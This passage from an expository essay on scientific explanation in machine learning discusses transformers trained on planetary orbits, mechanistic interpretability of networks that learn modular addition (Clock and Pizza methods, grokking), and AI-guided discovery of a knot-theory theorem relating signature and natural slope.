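| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
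| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The search method didn't cause this failure, because it found Newton's law in all five samples when Vafa and colleagues applied it to the comparison method's predictions. They conclude that the network uses different rules of thumb for different tasks and samples rather than a single law.

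The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, which the network couldn't work out from positions alone. As the derivation shows, a planet's mass cancels out of its orbit, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding two true force values from each test system to the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other, and the search returned another wrong formula, *m*₁/*e*^*r*. Unknown masses can't explain the poor result for our own solar system either, because they had rescaled the forces on each planet there so that its mass made no difference.

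The training data suggest a better explanation. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. A network could predict all of them with Kepler's laws and a different constant for each sun, so training did not require it to learn anything about forces.

### Recovering the inverse-square law

Three years earlier, in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) had obtained Newton's law from a neural network. They used NASA's figures for the positions of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) every half hour from 1980 to 2013, and kept the last three years for testing.

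For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, their network computed an interaction from the displacement between the two bodies and a number assigned to each. It added up the interactions acting on a body and divided by that body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusted both the network and the numbers. Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the part of the network that computed the interactions. The program tried over a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law, with the bodies' numbers in place of their masses.

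Those numbers were within about 9.1% of the true masses on average. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and refitted the numbers, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The transformer study had the same problem, because a body's own orbit gives almost no information about its mass.

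The researchers had built in a good deal:

- Bodies interact in pairs, and the interactions add up.
- Acceleration is force divided by a fixed number for each body, which is Newton's second law.
- The forces in a pair are equal and opposite, which is his third law.
- Only relative positions matter. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training, so that no direction in space was special.
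- The network received distances as logarithms and gave the strength of the force on a similar scale. This turns a law like 1/*r*² into a straight line.
- The search for formulas used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, had the distance ready-made as an input, and favoured short answers.

After all this, the force's dependence on distance and the two masses still had to be found from the data, as did the masses themselves. Finding these is a real result, but much less than Newton's theory. Anyone who already has the second law can derive the inverse-square law from Kepler's third law. NASA's positions, given every half hour for 33 years, were also calculated using the theory of gravitation and fitted to observations, so the data already reflected the law.

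Lemos and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that nobody can discover a theory without imposing some assumptions, and that theirs were essential. Newton also built on earlier work, such as Galileo's on falling bodies. But he had to come up with the idea that one kind of force acts on both planets and apples, while the network's designers could assume it.

Later programs have tried to build in less prior knowledge, with mixed success. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, used symbolic regression in stages. Their program found a formula for the force in a circular orbit, then Kepler's third law, and combined the two into the law of gravitation. From data on double stars, it also found the version of Kepler's law that contains *M* + *m*. However, they had calculated the forces from the orbits with Newton's second law, so the first stage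 mostly recovered a formula they had put in. Astronomers usually work out the masses of double stars from Kepler's law, so the double-star result may be partly circular too. Xia and Zhang say that symbolic regression still cannot discover deeper concepts, such as the symmetry of forces.

*AI-Newton* (2025) describes a program that defines its own concepts from noisy experimental data and arrives at Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation with no prior physical knowledge. Lemos and colleagues, by contrast, had assumed the second law. People still chose the program's experiments and designed the formal language in which it writes its concepts.

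### What later work found inside the transformers

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the transformer's failure on its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided positions into numbered bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover positions from the network's internal codes for the bins, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circle came out as four separate clouds of points. A network needs accurate positions to work out distances, and it needs distances to work out forces.

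They therefore trained small transformers on coordinates given as plain numbers. Errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, which they largely cured by adding noise to the positions during training. Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could use. For a short time step, Newton's laws imply that two are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

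They used linear probes to check what the networks had learned. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, with weights chosen to match some quantity as closely as possible. If the match is good, the quantity is easy to read from that activity.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

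A network given 100 past positions fits an ellipse and continues the curve, as Kepler would, while a network given only two works out the gravitational pull at the planet's current position. Oh and Jin imagined models that give much the same outputs by different methods, and these two networks are a real example. The network given 100 positions also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who kept only the most accurate network would therefore have discarded the Newtonian one.

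Calling it "Newtonian" is generous, though. All of Liu and colleagues' orbits were around the same sun. A planet's speed can be calculated from two positions, but its sun's mass cannot, so this network could not have handled Vafa and colleagues' data, in which the suns' masses differed by a factor of up to ten. The network also had to compute something like acceleration to make any prediction, so it is not very surprising that a probe could find it.

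*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports another Keplerian result. Its network learned from simulated positions and velocities without physical labels, and the frequencies it picked out varied as orbit size to the power −1.4991, very close to the −1.5 in Kepler's third law. But this relationship describes orbits, and nobody extracted a force from the network.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the original test damaged what it was meant to measure. They repeated Vafa and colleagues' experiment and used a linear probe on the network before fine-tuning. The probe's estimates of the force correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for the same kind of probe applied directly to the positions. After fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05. All the suns in the fine-tuning data had the same mass,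 and training on this narrow set weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance.

This is a good reason to doubt that the transformer had learned nothing about forces, but it doesn't show that the transformer had learned Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, below the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues count as only a partial match. Symbolic regression on the probe's estimates gave 1/*r*² plus a leftover term, and Internò and colleagues call the formula an approximation.

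Vafa and colleagues had already explained why they didn't rely on probes. A probe can find many quantities in a network's activity, but it can't show which of them the network uses. Researchers could test whether the network uses the force by altering the internal activity that corresponds to it and checking whether the predicted orbit bends as it should. None of these studies reports such a test.

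Posner and colleagues cite the original experiment as the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that the main difficulty is that models often haven't learned the mechanism, rather than that they are hard to interpret. The later work makes this less certain for orbits, since information about the force was present in the model. But Liu and colleagues admit that their probes worked only because they knew what to look for. Nobody in these studies has obtained the law from a general-purpose transformer without already knowing it.

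### The four tests applied to orbits

| Result | Holds outside its data | Predicts interventions | Usable without a model | Connected with other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's laws | For other planets and moons, not for bodies that escape | No | Yes | Yes, since Newton |
| Newton's law of gravitation | Almost everywhere, with tiny errors for Mercury | Yes | Yes | Yes, with falling bodies and tides |
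| Vafa and colleagues' transformer | For new systems of the same kind | Poor on forces, not tested on pushes | No | No |
| The five formulas from it | No, each sample gave a different one | No | People can state them but have no use for them | No |
| Lemos and colleagues' formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly by design |
| Liu and colleagues' network with two positions | Not tested, and it should fail for other suns | Not tested | No | Only through the researchers' probes |

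Lemos and colleagues' formula does so well because it is Newton's law, which people have been testing for over three centuries. If nobody had known the law, the team would have had a formula that fitted one solar system and would still have had to test it elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that has learned a mechanism would perform better in situations unlike its training data. Pushing the planet in the middle of an orbit would be a good test. The network given two positions would soon be using only positions from after the push, while the one given 100 would still be fitting an ellipse to positions from before it.

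A network doesn't necessarily need a law of force to predict the effect of a push. *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019) describes a model trained on the orbits of five planets and the dwarf planet Ceres. Without being given or learning Newton's laws, the model correctly predicted the path of a device launched from the Earth's orbit at a higher speed than the Earth's. Its designers had built in the general form that equations of motion take in physics, and the model learned the rest as a function that nobody had written down. So a model can predict the effects of some interventions even if people can't state what it has learned.

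### Whether a short formula is an explanation

People who use symbolic regression usually hope that the shortest formula that fits will turn out to be the mechanism. Vinuesa and colleagues defend this hope on the grounds that explanation in science typically relies on finding causal mechanisms that are as simple as the data allow. A formula with few parts is too inflexible to fit noise, so it is more likely to hold for new cases. Lemos and colleagues' formula, for example, outperformed the network it came from.

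Vinuesa and colleagues would even give up some accuracy for simplicity. As an example, they say that Kepler's ellipses were less accurate than Ptolemy's older system, in which planets moved on combinations of circles. But Kepler's tables were far more accurate than any earlier ones. Copernicus's system would be a better example, because it put the sun in the middle but predicted the planets' positions about as badly as Ptolemy's.

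Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, ask when a shorter description amounts to understanding. A clever stenographer could have rewritten Brahe's records in shorthand and fitted them into a much thinner book, and nobody would have learned anything about the planets. Kepler also shortened the records, but by finding a pattern that let him work out positions Brahe hadn't recorded. A standard way to measure this kind of saving is to say that a theory compresses the data if

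length of the theory + length of what it leaves unexplained < length of the data

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding makes short descriptions possible but is not the same as having one. They also think people prefer simple principles partly for social reasons, because experts have to show others that they understand something and teachers have to pass that understanding on. A network trained only to predict has to do neither. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, some of the appeal of a short formula comes from these social needs and is not evidence about nature.

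Length doesn't even distinguish Kepler's laws from Newton's if the data are only orbits. A thousand positions in a plane take 2,000 numbers. Kepler's laws reduce them to five: the size, shape and direction of the ellipse, the planet's starting point and a constant for the sun. Newton's laws also need five: two for the starting position, two for the starting velocity and one for the sun's mass. Newton's theory has the advantage only when the data also include falling apples, tides and comets, which Kepler's laws don't cover. Covering more phenomena with a simpler structure is the kind of progress that matters to Shalyt and colleagues.

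A formula can also be short without being causal. Newton's law takes eight of the symbols that Vafa and colleagues allowed, counting each variable, number and operation. Four of their five nonsensical formulas are shorter, and the one for Galaxy 5 takes only four symbols. Vinuesa and colleagues could fairly reply that simplicity counts only among formulas that fit the facts, and these fitted only a network's mistakes. But Kepler's third law is short and fits the facts very well, and it isn't causal either. An astronomer can use it to calculate a planet's distance from its period as easily as its period from its distance, just as anyone can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow.

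The length of a formula also depends on which symbols the user supplies. Lemos and colleagues gave their program the distance between two bodies as a single symbol. Without it, the program would have had to build the distance from three coordinates, which would have made Newton's law a much longer formula.

Besides simplicity, Vinuesa and colleagues want relationships that still hold under intervention. Nobody can move a planet to see what happens, but Newton's law applies to all masses, including ones that people can move. In 1798 Henry Cavendish hung a rod with a small lead ball at each end from a thin wire and placed large lead balls near the small ones. The rod turned slightly towards them, and when he moved the large balls to the other side, it turned the other way.

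## Modular addition: a network whose method has been worked out

Researchers have altered the internal activity of networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, to see whether the output changes as expected. The orbit studies lacked this test. The work on modular addition belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out, step by step, how a trained network turns its input into its output. The work has produced one of the most complete answers to the how question for any network, although researchers still disagree about one step.

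### Addition on a clock face

Five hours after 9 o'clock, it is 2 o'clock. Modular addition works the same way on a clock with any number of hours, *p*. We add two numbers, divide the sum by *p* and keep the remainder. If the clock has seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, then 3 + 5 gives 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

A network could memorise the answers or learn the rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the rule is much shorter, since one operation replaces a table of *p*² sums. For a seven-hour clock, the table has 49 entries. Memorising some of them doesn't help with the rest, so researchers can check whether the network has learned the rule by testing it on sums left out of training. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes after 3.

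Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does these sums. It places the numbers around a circle and adds by rotating. On the seven-hour clock, each candidate answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* gets a score:

score = cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only for the right answer. For 3 + 5, the scores are:

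| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The network can't start by adding 3 and 5, because that is the task it has to learn. It looks up a sine and a cosine for each number and combines them with the addition formulas of trigonometry. With *w* = 2π/7, these give

cos(8*w*) = cos(3*w*)cos(5*w*) − sin(3*w*)sin(5*w*) = (−0.9010)(−0.2225) − (0.4339)(−0.9749) ≈ 0.6235

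sin(8*w*) = sin(3*w*)cos(5*w*) + cos(3*w*)sin(5*w*) = (0.4339)(−0.2225) + (−0.9010)(−0.9749) ≈ 0.7818

These are the cosine and sine of one seventh of a turn, which is the position of the number 1. A third formula turns them into the scores:

score = cos(8*w*)cos(*cw*) + sin(8*w*)sin(*cw*)

For *c* = 1 this is 0.6235² + 0.7818², or 1. For *c* = 2 it is 0.6235 × (−0.2225) + 0.7818 × 0.9749, or 0.62.

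On a larger clock the neighbours come much closer to the right answer. With 113 hours they score 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network gets round this by using several circles at once. On a circle of frequency 2, each step of one hour covers two sevenths of a turn, and on a circle of frequency 3 it covers three sevenths. Adding up the scores from different circles separates the right answer from the rest:

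| Frequencies used | Right answer | One hour away | Two hours away | Three hours away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

### The evidence from inside the transformer

Nanda and colleagues used a clock with 113 hours, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these sums and tested it on the rest. Judging by its dimensions, the network has about 227,000 settings. They trained it with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the settings unless the training data push them back up.

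The network soon got all its training sums right but still got nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the others rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues found waves in the network's settings. A 113-hour clock allows 56 frequencies, and the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Most neurons each dealt with a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. The combinations of neurons that feed into the output matched the cosine or sine of the sum, as the addition formulas require, with 93% to 98% of the variation explained.

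Patterns like these can mislead, as the probes of the orbit networks showed, so the researchers also intervened on the network. Erasing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while erasing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons' activity with the formulas raised the error by only 3%. When the researchers removed the ten directions of neuron activity that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than guessing. This is much stronger evidence than a relevance map gives, because the account predicted what would happen when the researchers changed the network's internal parts.

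Knowing the method also let the researchers see what happened during the long delay. They measured how well copies of the network from earlier in training performed with the five frequencies alone. This measure began to improve thousands of passes before the test results did. The network built its new method between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while still relying partly on memorised answers. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on the test sums rose sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, says that researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely for grokking.

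### Why waves have the largest margin

This doesn't explain why training produced a network that uses sines and cosines, when many networks could do the same sums without them.

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives an answer based on the *margin*. A network's margin on one sum is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and its overall margin is its smallest margin on any sum. In the seven-hour example with one frequency, the margin is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

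Larger settings give a larger margin without any change of method. In the networks that Morwani and colleagues study, doubling every setting multiplies all the scores by eight, so they compare networks whose settings have the same total size. An earlier theorem links this comparison to training. If the training objective penalizes large settings, the best possible network approaches the largest margin as the penalty is reduced toward zero.

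They prove that any network with the largest margin has two properties:

- Each neuron's input and output weights are waves of one frequency.
- Every possible frequency appears in at least one neuron.

A neuron's contribution at each frequency depends on the product of three strengths, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. If a neuron divides its weights evenly between two frequencies without increasing their total size, each strength falls by a factor of √2, and each product falls to about 0.35 of its original value. The two products add up to only about 0.71 of the original, so a neuron contributes most when it puts all its weight on one frequency.

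The network as a whole has the largest margin when it uses every frequency. Suppose the seven-hour network's total score is fixed and divided equally among its frequencies. Dividing the scores in the last table by the number of frequencies gives a margin of 0.38 with one frequency, 0.80 with two and 1.17 with all three.

The theorem covers a simpler network than the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed. It has one hidden layer of neurons that square their input, and it needs at least 4(*p* − 1) of them, or 448 for a 113-hour clock. It trains on every sum, leaving none for testing. The penalty on its settings is also unusual. In an experiment with standard neurons and an ordinary penalty, Morwani and colleagues found that a typical neuron had about 90% of its strength in one frequency, close to the prediction.

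The theorem also implies that a network on a 113-hour clock should use all 56 frequencies, but the transformer used five. Margin maximisation therefore explains the waves quite well, but not why there were only five frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks use far fewer frequencies if they have more layers or can learn their own representation of each number, as the transformer could. The number of frequencies then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours.

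### How training arrives at the waves

Training doesn't always produce a network with the largest margin, which is its best possible outcome. More recent work tracks how the settings change during training.

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) studied networks that begin with very small weights. These networks learn in steps. Most neurons have almost no effect at first. Then some grow quickly, the error drops, and there is another wait before the next step. In one experiment, the researchers represented the numbers on a 20-hour clock by a pattern made of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest wave first and the weakest last.

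If each number is just a separate symbol, however, all the frequencies are equally strong. According to He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the random starting weights then determine which frequency each neuron learns. Any list of random weights is a mixture of waves of every frequency. Within each neuron the waves grow separately, and a wave grows faster the larger it already is and the better its input and output parts line up. The wave with the best start soon dominates, a process He and colleagues compare to a lottery. In their network of 512 neurons on a 23-hour clock, each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

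From earlier research, He and colleagues knew that waves would appear, and they described the weights as waves from the outset. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) wanted to derive the waves from the training data. They distinguish the "reverse" question of which method a trained network uses from the "forward" question of why training should produce that method. These are close to the how and why questions about the model.

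Their explanation starts from a simple property of addition. If the first number stays the same and the second goes up by one, the sum moves one place round the clock. The first number therefore acts as a shift, and a shift by 3 followed by a shift by 5 is a shift by 8. A shifted wave keeps its frequency and only its starting point moves, while most other patterns look different after a shift. So in the equations for early training, each frequency develops almost independently of the others.

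Wang and colleagues also trained networks after replacing 10% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, a network memorised everything, including the random answers, and got none of the test sums right. With a little weight decay, it learned the rule but still memorised the random answers. With more, it learned the rule without memorising them, and with too much it learned nothing. They explain this by treating weight decay as a threshold that a neuron's waves must grow fast enough to cross. The theory holds for two-layer networks that start with small weights, so applying it to a transformer requires some extrapolation.

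These results show a good deal about why a network relies on waves. Waves are easy to learn because of the data, they replace memorised answers because of weight decay, and the random starting weights determine which frequencies the network ends up using. The transformer probably used frequency 14 and not 15 by luck, much as a fitting method might happen to select the brass barometer over the steel one.

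### Clocks and pizzas

The method Nanda and colleagues found is now known as the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a small change to the transformer that seemed to produce a different method. Transformers have a component called attention, which can multiply information about one input by information about another. Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, so the network could no longer use it to multiply sines and cosines.

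The altered network still learned the task. It placed the numbers on circles as before, but it took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza method because the regions around the lines look like slices.

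Halfway points close to the centre are hard to assign to a slice. The scores are the Clock scores multiplied by |cos(π(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|, for frequency 1, so they shrink when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On the seven-hour clock, four pairs add up to 1:

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
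| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8. The halfway point therefore can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. A Pizza network needs several circles to compensate. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network got 33% of sums right using only one of its circles and 91% using three, while the Clock network got every sum right using three.

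Both methods rely on waves, but some networks seem to use neither. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues also found numbers arranged in lines and in more complicated curves, but did not explain most of these cases.

McCracken and colleagues think the variety is superficial. They compare what networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about breaking a large clock into smaller ones. Suppose an answer on a 91-hour clock leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. Each frequency in a network narrows down the answer in a similar way, but less precisely, because it favours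 a group of nearby candidates over the rest. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same method.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own Clock and Pizza networks and examined the neurons that respond to each frequency. If the Clock network added angles before this stage, its points should have lain on the rim of a circle, but in both networks the points filled a disc, as halfway points would. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

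If they are right, Nanda and colleagues were wrong about the middle of the calculation. Their findings about the circles, the five frequencies and the effects of erasing them would still hold, because the Clock and Pizza methods share these features. Researchers can also tell the methods apart by experiment. He and colleagues calculated the scores for an idealised two-layer network in which the distance between the two numbers matters, as it does in the Pizza method. For 3 + 5 on the seven-hour clock, the right answer scores 2.5, while 6 and 3 (the doubles of 3 and 5) score 0.75 and the other wrong answers score −1. An ideal Clock with all three frequencies gives every wrong answer the same score.

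### Many explanations of one network

More careful experiments might settle the dispute about the Clock. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe a harder problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests on one network.

They used a network small enough to check every possibility. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs "yes" if exactly one of its two yes-or-no inputs is "yes". They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task by themselves, and found 85 that did it perfectly. They then asked which simpler logical steps, such as AND and OR, the neurons in each circuit could be carrying out, and found about 536 consistent answers per circuit on average.

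They also worked in the other direction, starting with a proposed method and looking for neurons that behave like its steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the method, made the matching change in the network and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tried two methods for XOR, and both passed perfectly in many different places in the network.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

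Méloux and colleagues did not study modular addition, and the problem may be less severe there. A network with two yes-or-no inputs has only four cases, so very different accounts can fit them all. The account with five frequencies has to fit 12,769 sums with 113 scores each, and it explains 95% of the variation in those scores. But researchers can still disagree about harder tasks. McCracken and colleagues describe a dispute about networks that learn to combine rearrangements of a list. One team extended the Clock idea to these networks, while another analyzed networks trained under identical conditions and found a different method.

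Someone who mainly wants to predict or control a network may not mind having several explanations. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who wants the one true explanation needs stricter tests, because preferring the simplest circuit did not single one out in these experiments.

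It therefore seems safer not to claim that anyone has found *the* explanation of the transformer. Researchers have good evidence that it represents the numbers as waves and needs five frequencies. They have weaker evidence about how it combines the waves, and there may be no single correct answer about which neurons carry out which step. Similarly, biologists can know that the heart pumps blood by contracting even if they haven't settled the role of every cell.

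### Mechanisms, and the doubt about scale

The comparison with biology has philosophical support. Many philosophers of science hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing its mechanism, including how the parts are organised. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that the usual methods of explainable AI examine isolated aspects of a system and miss how it works as a whole. They recommend the strategies life scientists use to discover mechanisms, such as dividing a system into parts and intervening on them. Nanda and colleagues' experiments are good examples of these strategies.

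In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed defining mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are about the model, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace causes step by step and could turn out to be false. The Clock meets the last condition, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues may have shown that it is false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the field depends on an optimistic conjecture, roughly that people can understand the explanations networks contain.

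Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt this for large models. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that the behaviour of a complex system often can't be reduced to a few simple mechanisms, and that a huge model may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand. They would rather start from the large-scale patterns in a model's activity and examine lower-level mechanisms only where that helps.

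Nanda and colleagues raised part of this problem, noting that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. The choice of task may matter more than size. Modular addition has a short rule that the researchers knew before they began, so they could recognise the addition formulas. Nobody has a short rule for telling cats from dogs or recognising a handwritten 7.

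Small cases can still help researchers study large models by suggesting what to look for. Kunin and colleagues note that researchers have observed similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic. This is encouraging, but finding a familiar pattern in one part of a model falls far short of explaining the whole model.

### A principle about networks

The studies of modular addition found a general pattern. Networks that learn this task under a penalty on the size of their weights tend to build waves, with each neuron specialising in one frequency. This pattern does fairly well on the four tests for a scientific principle. It holds for clocks of many sizes and for several kinds of network, although Zhong and colleagues' lines and curves may be exceptions. People can state it without a network, and for simple networks it follows from the margin theorem and the way addition shifts the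 answer.

Knowing the method also helps researchers predict the effects of interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between memorising and the general method. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of training sums grows, while the general method needs weights of about the same size. They predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would go back to memorising if its training continued on a small enough set of sums, and it did. Wang and colleagues used their theory to predict which waves would appear in networks trained on XOR with larger numbers, and found them.

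All these discoveries are about networks. Nobody learned anything new about addition, since the researchers had used the rule to write every answer in the training data. The trigonometry wasn't new either. Ptolemy used an equivalent of the addition formulas in the second century to calculate his astronomical tables.

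## Knot theory: from an attribution to a theorem

In 2021, a network learned a relationship between two properties of knots. Mathematicians already knew the rule for modular addition, but this relationship was new to them. They used an attribution to decide where to look, then proved that the relationship holds and found out why.

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Two knots are equivalent if somebody could turn one into the other without cutting the string. Equivalence is hard to judge by eye, so mathematicians calculate *invariants*, quantities that are the same for any two equivalent knots.

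One invariant is the *signature*, which is always an even whole number. To find it, mathematicians take a surface whose edge is the knot, like a soap film on a bent wire, and record in a table how loops drawn on the surface wind around one another. The table has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, and the signature is the number of positive ones minus the number of negative ones.

Other invariants come from geometry. The space around most knots has a natural *hyperbolic* geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Each of these knots has only one such geometry, so any length or volume measured in it is an invariant.

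Three of these measurements describe a tube around the knot, inflated until it touches itself. If somebody cut the tube's surface open and laid it flat, it would form a parallelogram. One side is the longitude, which runs once along the knot, and the other is the meridian, which goes once round the tube. If the longitude lies along the bottom, three numbers fix the shape:

- λ is the length of the longitude.
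- *a* is how far the meridian leans sideways.
- *b* is how high it rises.

### From a dozen measurements to three

Nobody knew of a connection between the signature and hyperbolic geometry. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), a team that included researchers from the AI company DeepMind and the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, looked for one in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*. They calculated invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings, then trained a small neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. The network was right for 78% of held-out knots, against a baseline of 25%. It was never off by more than 2, which is the smallest possible error because signatures are even.

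The team then measured how strongly the network's error responded to a small change in each input, averaged over all the knots. The inputs λ, *a* and *b* stood out. A new network trained on these three alone did as well as the first.

This retraining is better evidence than the attribution. Even if the gradients were a poor guide to the first network, the second network's success shows that the three numbers contain as much usable information about the signature as all twelve. But neither the attribution nor the retraining gave a formula.

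### The natural slope

The mathematicians plotted *a* against the signature, coloured the points by λ and saw a curved pattern. They found that they could straighten it with a new quantity, which they called the natural slope:

natural slope = λ*a*/(*a*² + *b*²)

To see what the natural slope means geometrically, suppose an ant on the tube sets off from the meridian at a right angle and walks straight ahead until it meets the meridian again. It has travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number, which need not be whole, is the natural slope. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, the slope is zero.

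Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give two examples:

| Knot | λ | *a* | *b* | Natural slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁, the stevedore knot | 3.9279 | 0.7237 | 1.0160 | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.7228 | −1.2838 | 0.5145 | −18.61 | −16 |

The slope is close to twice the signature in both cases. A linear model that used only the slope got 78% of signatures right, so a short formula captured what the network had learned from the geometry.

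### A conjecture that millions of knots supported

The slope and twice the signature are rarely equal, so the team needed a limit on the gap between them. Their first conjecture was that the gap could grow only in proportion to the volume of the space around the knot, which is finite in hyperbolic geometry:

|2 × signature − slope| < *c*₁ × volume + *c*₂

The same two constants had to work for every hyperbolic knot. The conjecture was false, although several large datasets supported it. The mathematicians suspected that certain braided knots might violate it, generated about 36,000 of them and found counterexamples.

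Davies, Juhász and colleagues also proved that no choice of constants could make the conjecture true. When three strands of a knot run in the same direction, each full twist of them together lowers the slope by about 9 (three squared) but lowers twice the signature by only about 8. After 1,000 twists, the slope is roughly −9,000 and twice the signature is roughly −8,000, a gap of about 1,000. The gap keeps growing with more twists, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

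Such knots rarely appear in random samples, so a larger sample would probably just have made people more confident in the conjecture. The storm model that failed on high ground had the same weakness. The mathematicians found the problem because they knew enough about knots to guess where to look.

### The theorem and its proof

They then proved a revised version. There is a constant *c* such that, for every hyperbolic knot *K*,

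|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* × vol(*K*)/inj(*K*)³

- σ(*K*) is the signature, and slope(*K*) is the natural slope.
- vol(*K*) is the volume of the space around the knot. The smallest possible value is about 2.03, for the figure-eight knot.
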